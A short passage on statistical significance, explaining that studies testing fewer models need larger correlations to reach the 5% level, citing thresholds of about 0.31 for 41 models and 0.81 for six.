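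The fewer models a study tests, the larger a correlation must be to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is about 0.31 with 41 models, as in Kumar and colleagues' study, and 0.81 with six, as in CoopEval.
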